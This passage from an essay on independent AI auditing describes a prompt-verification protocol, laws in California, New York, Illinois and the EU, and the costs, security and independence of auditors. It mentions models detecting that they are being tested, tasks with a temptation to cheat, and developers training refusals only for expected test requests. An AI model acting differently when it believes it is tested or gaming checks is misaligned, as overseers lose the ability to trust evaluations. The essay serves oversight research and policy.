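4. If the company won't run a prompt or show an answer, it records the refusal with a reason and offers another way to settle the question. For the nerve agent request, a chemist with security clearance could read the answer privately and report whether it contained usable instructions.
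5. Some weeks later, the specialist sends the same prompts from ordinary customer accounts and asks for proof that the committed model wrote the replies.
6. The aide publishes the number of runs, the results and every refusal of access. The company may remove dangerous details, but it may not remove the fact that it refused something.

The technical part would be affordable and would probably cost less than the specialist's time. Suppose the aide runs 200 prompts five times each, at about 1,000 tokens a run, on a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce all 1,000 proofs in about two and a half hours. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes, and an ordinary server could check them in about five hours.

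A developer that had trained its model to refuse only the requests visitors usually think of would have good reason to turn down this visit, because the visit, unlike the old demonstration, could expose how narrow that training was.

The model may still detect that it is being tested. The customer accounts in the fifth step help, but a request for a nerve agent may look like a test from any account. The specialist could add ordinary tasks that contain a temptation to cheat, which are harder to recognise as tests.

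Even this version tests the product more than its developers. To learn how the company treats warnings, the aide could ask it to commit to a numbered list of safety alerts, then choose which numbers to inspect. The commitment would show that nobody had changed the list after the aide chose, but not that the list was complete. The aide could look for missing alerts by comparing the list with engineers' messages about alerts, much as the investigators at OpenAI used the agents' message board.

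Few aides could do all this in a two-hour visit. An independent body could run a session every few months and let officials contribute prompts. Visitors could still see the short demonstration, as long as they could compare it with the published log.

### What the law requires

Developers already have to do some of this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties under American state laws, and the European Union has its own rules:

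| Rule | What companies must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | State authorities; no compulsory outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | State authorities, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
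| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers have similar duties, and must undergo annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most advanced models | The EU's AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines give data to approved researchers who study risks to society | National regulators approve the researchers |

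Outsiders can check whether a company follows its published framework, but the framework may require little. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive safety standards in existing regulations, which mostly require companies to have some kind of policy. An auditor in Illinois might correctly confirm that a company had followed a weak framework. They also found that the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They rated the EU code as more complete.

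Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident, and Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. California's law is stronger on redaction. It lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code that helps companies comply with it is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The code also allows a company to skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of who is qualified.

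The Digital Services Act comes closest to managed access. A platform may object that a researcher's request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it must propose another way to provide suitable data. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which would have helped the academics who studied Facebook without knowing what data they could request. However, the law covers only platforms and search engines. Even if an AI developer runs one, researchers couldn't use the law to demand general records of how it trains and tests its models.

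### Cost, secrecy and the supply of auditors

Several million dollars a year for a high-level audit would be a heavy burden for a small developer, but $5 million is only about a thousandth of the more than $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered spending on Goodfire. Delays to a release may cost a large company more than the auditors' fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the level of assurance to the risk, and points out that if only responsible developers pay for audits, their less careful rivals gain an advantage, which is a good reason to require audits by law. Customers would also save money by relying on one thorough audit instead of each doing a shallow one.

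Security is a more serious objection, because an auditor with full access could leak the weights or be bribed to steal them. Companies can reduce this risk by making auditors work on site with monitored computers and by dividing the secrets among several people. In mergers, a separate "clean team" already reads a competitor's confidential files under similar arrangements. Anthropic has thousands of employees, so six more people with comparable access add little risk. The risk would grow at the higher levels, which involve several teams and many subcontractors. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful there, because they let auditors check some claims without handling the secrets.

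There are also too few auditors. A thorough audit needs specialists in AI testing, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for its parts, and that the field train and accredit academics. Auditors may also refuse the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits they could not afford to lose, so Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. They warn that demanding more audits than competent people can carry out will encourage auditors to cut corners. Illinois has given the profession until 2028 to grow, which is not long.

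More auditors would not help much if they all depended on the companies they audited. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditors had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a board to set standards for the auditors of public companies and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. In other fields the benchmark is often 10 or 15 per cent, which would be difficult to meet in an industry with so few large developers. Many of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that would probably gain work from compulsory audits, so readers should be somewhat wary of their enthusiasm.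 However, these proposals would restrict their employers too.

Developers could still influence the oversight body by lobbying it or hiring its staff. The paper suggests that the body appoint a second auditor, with the same access, to repeat some audits, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But the field is so small that the two auditors may well be friends.
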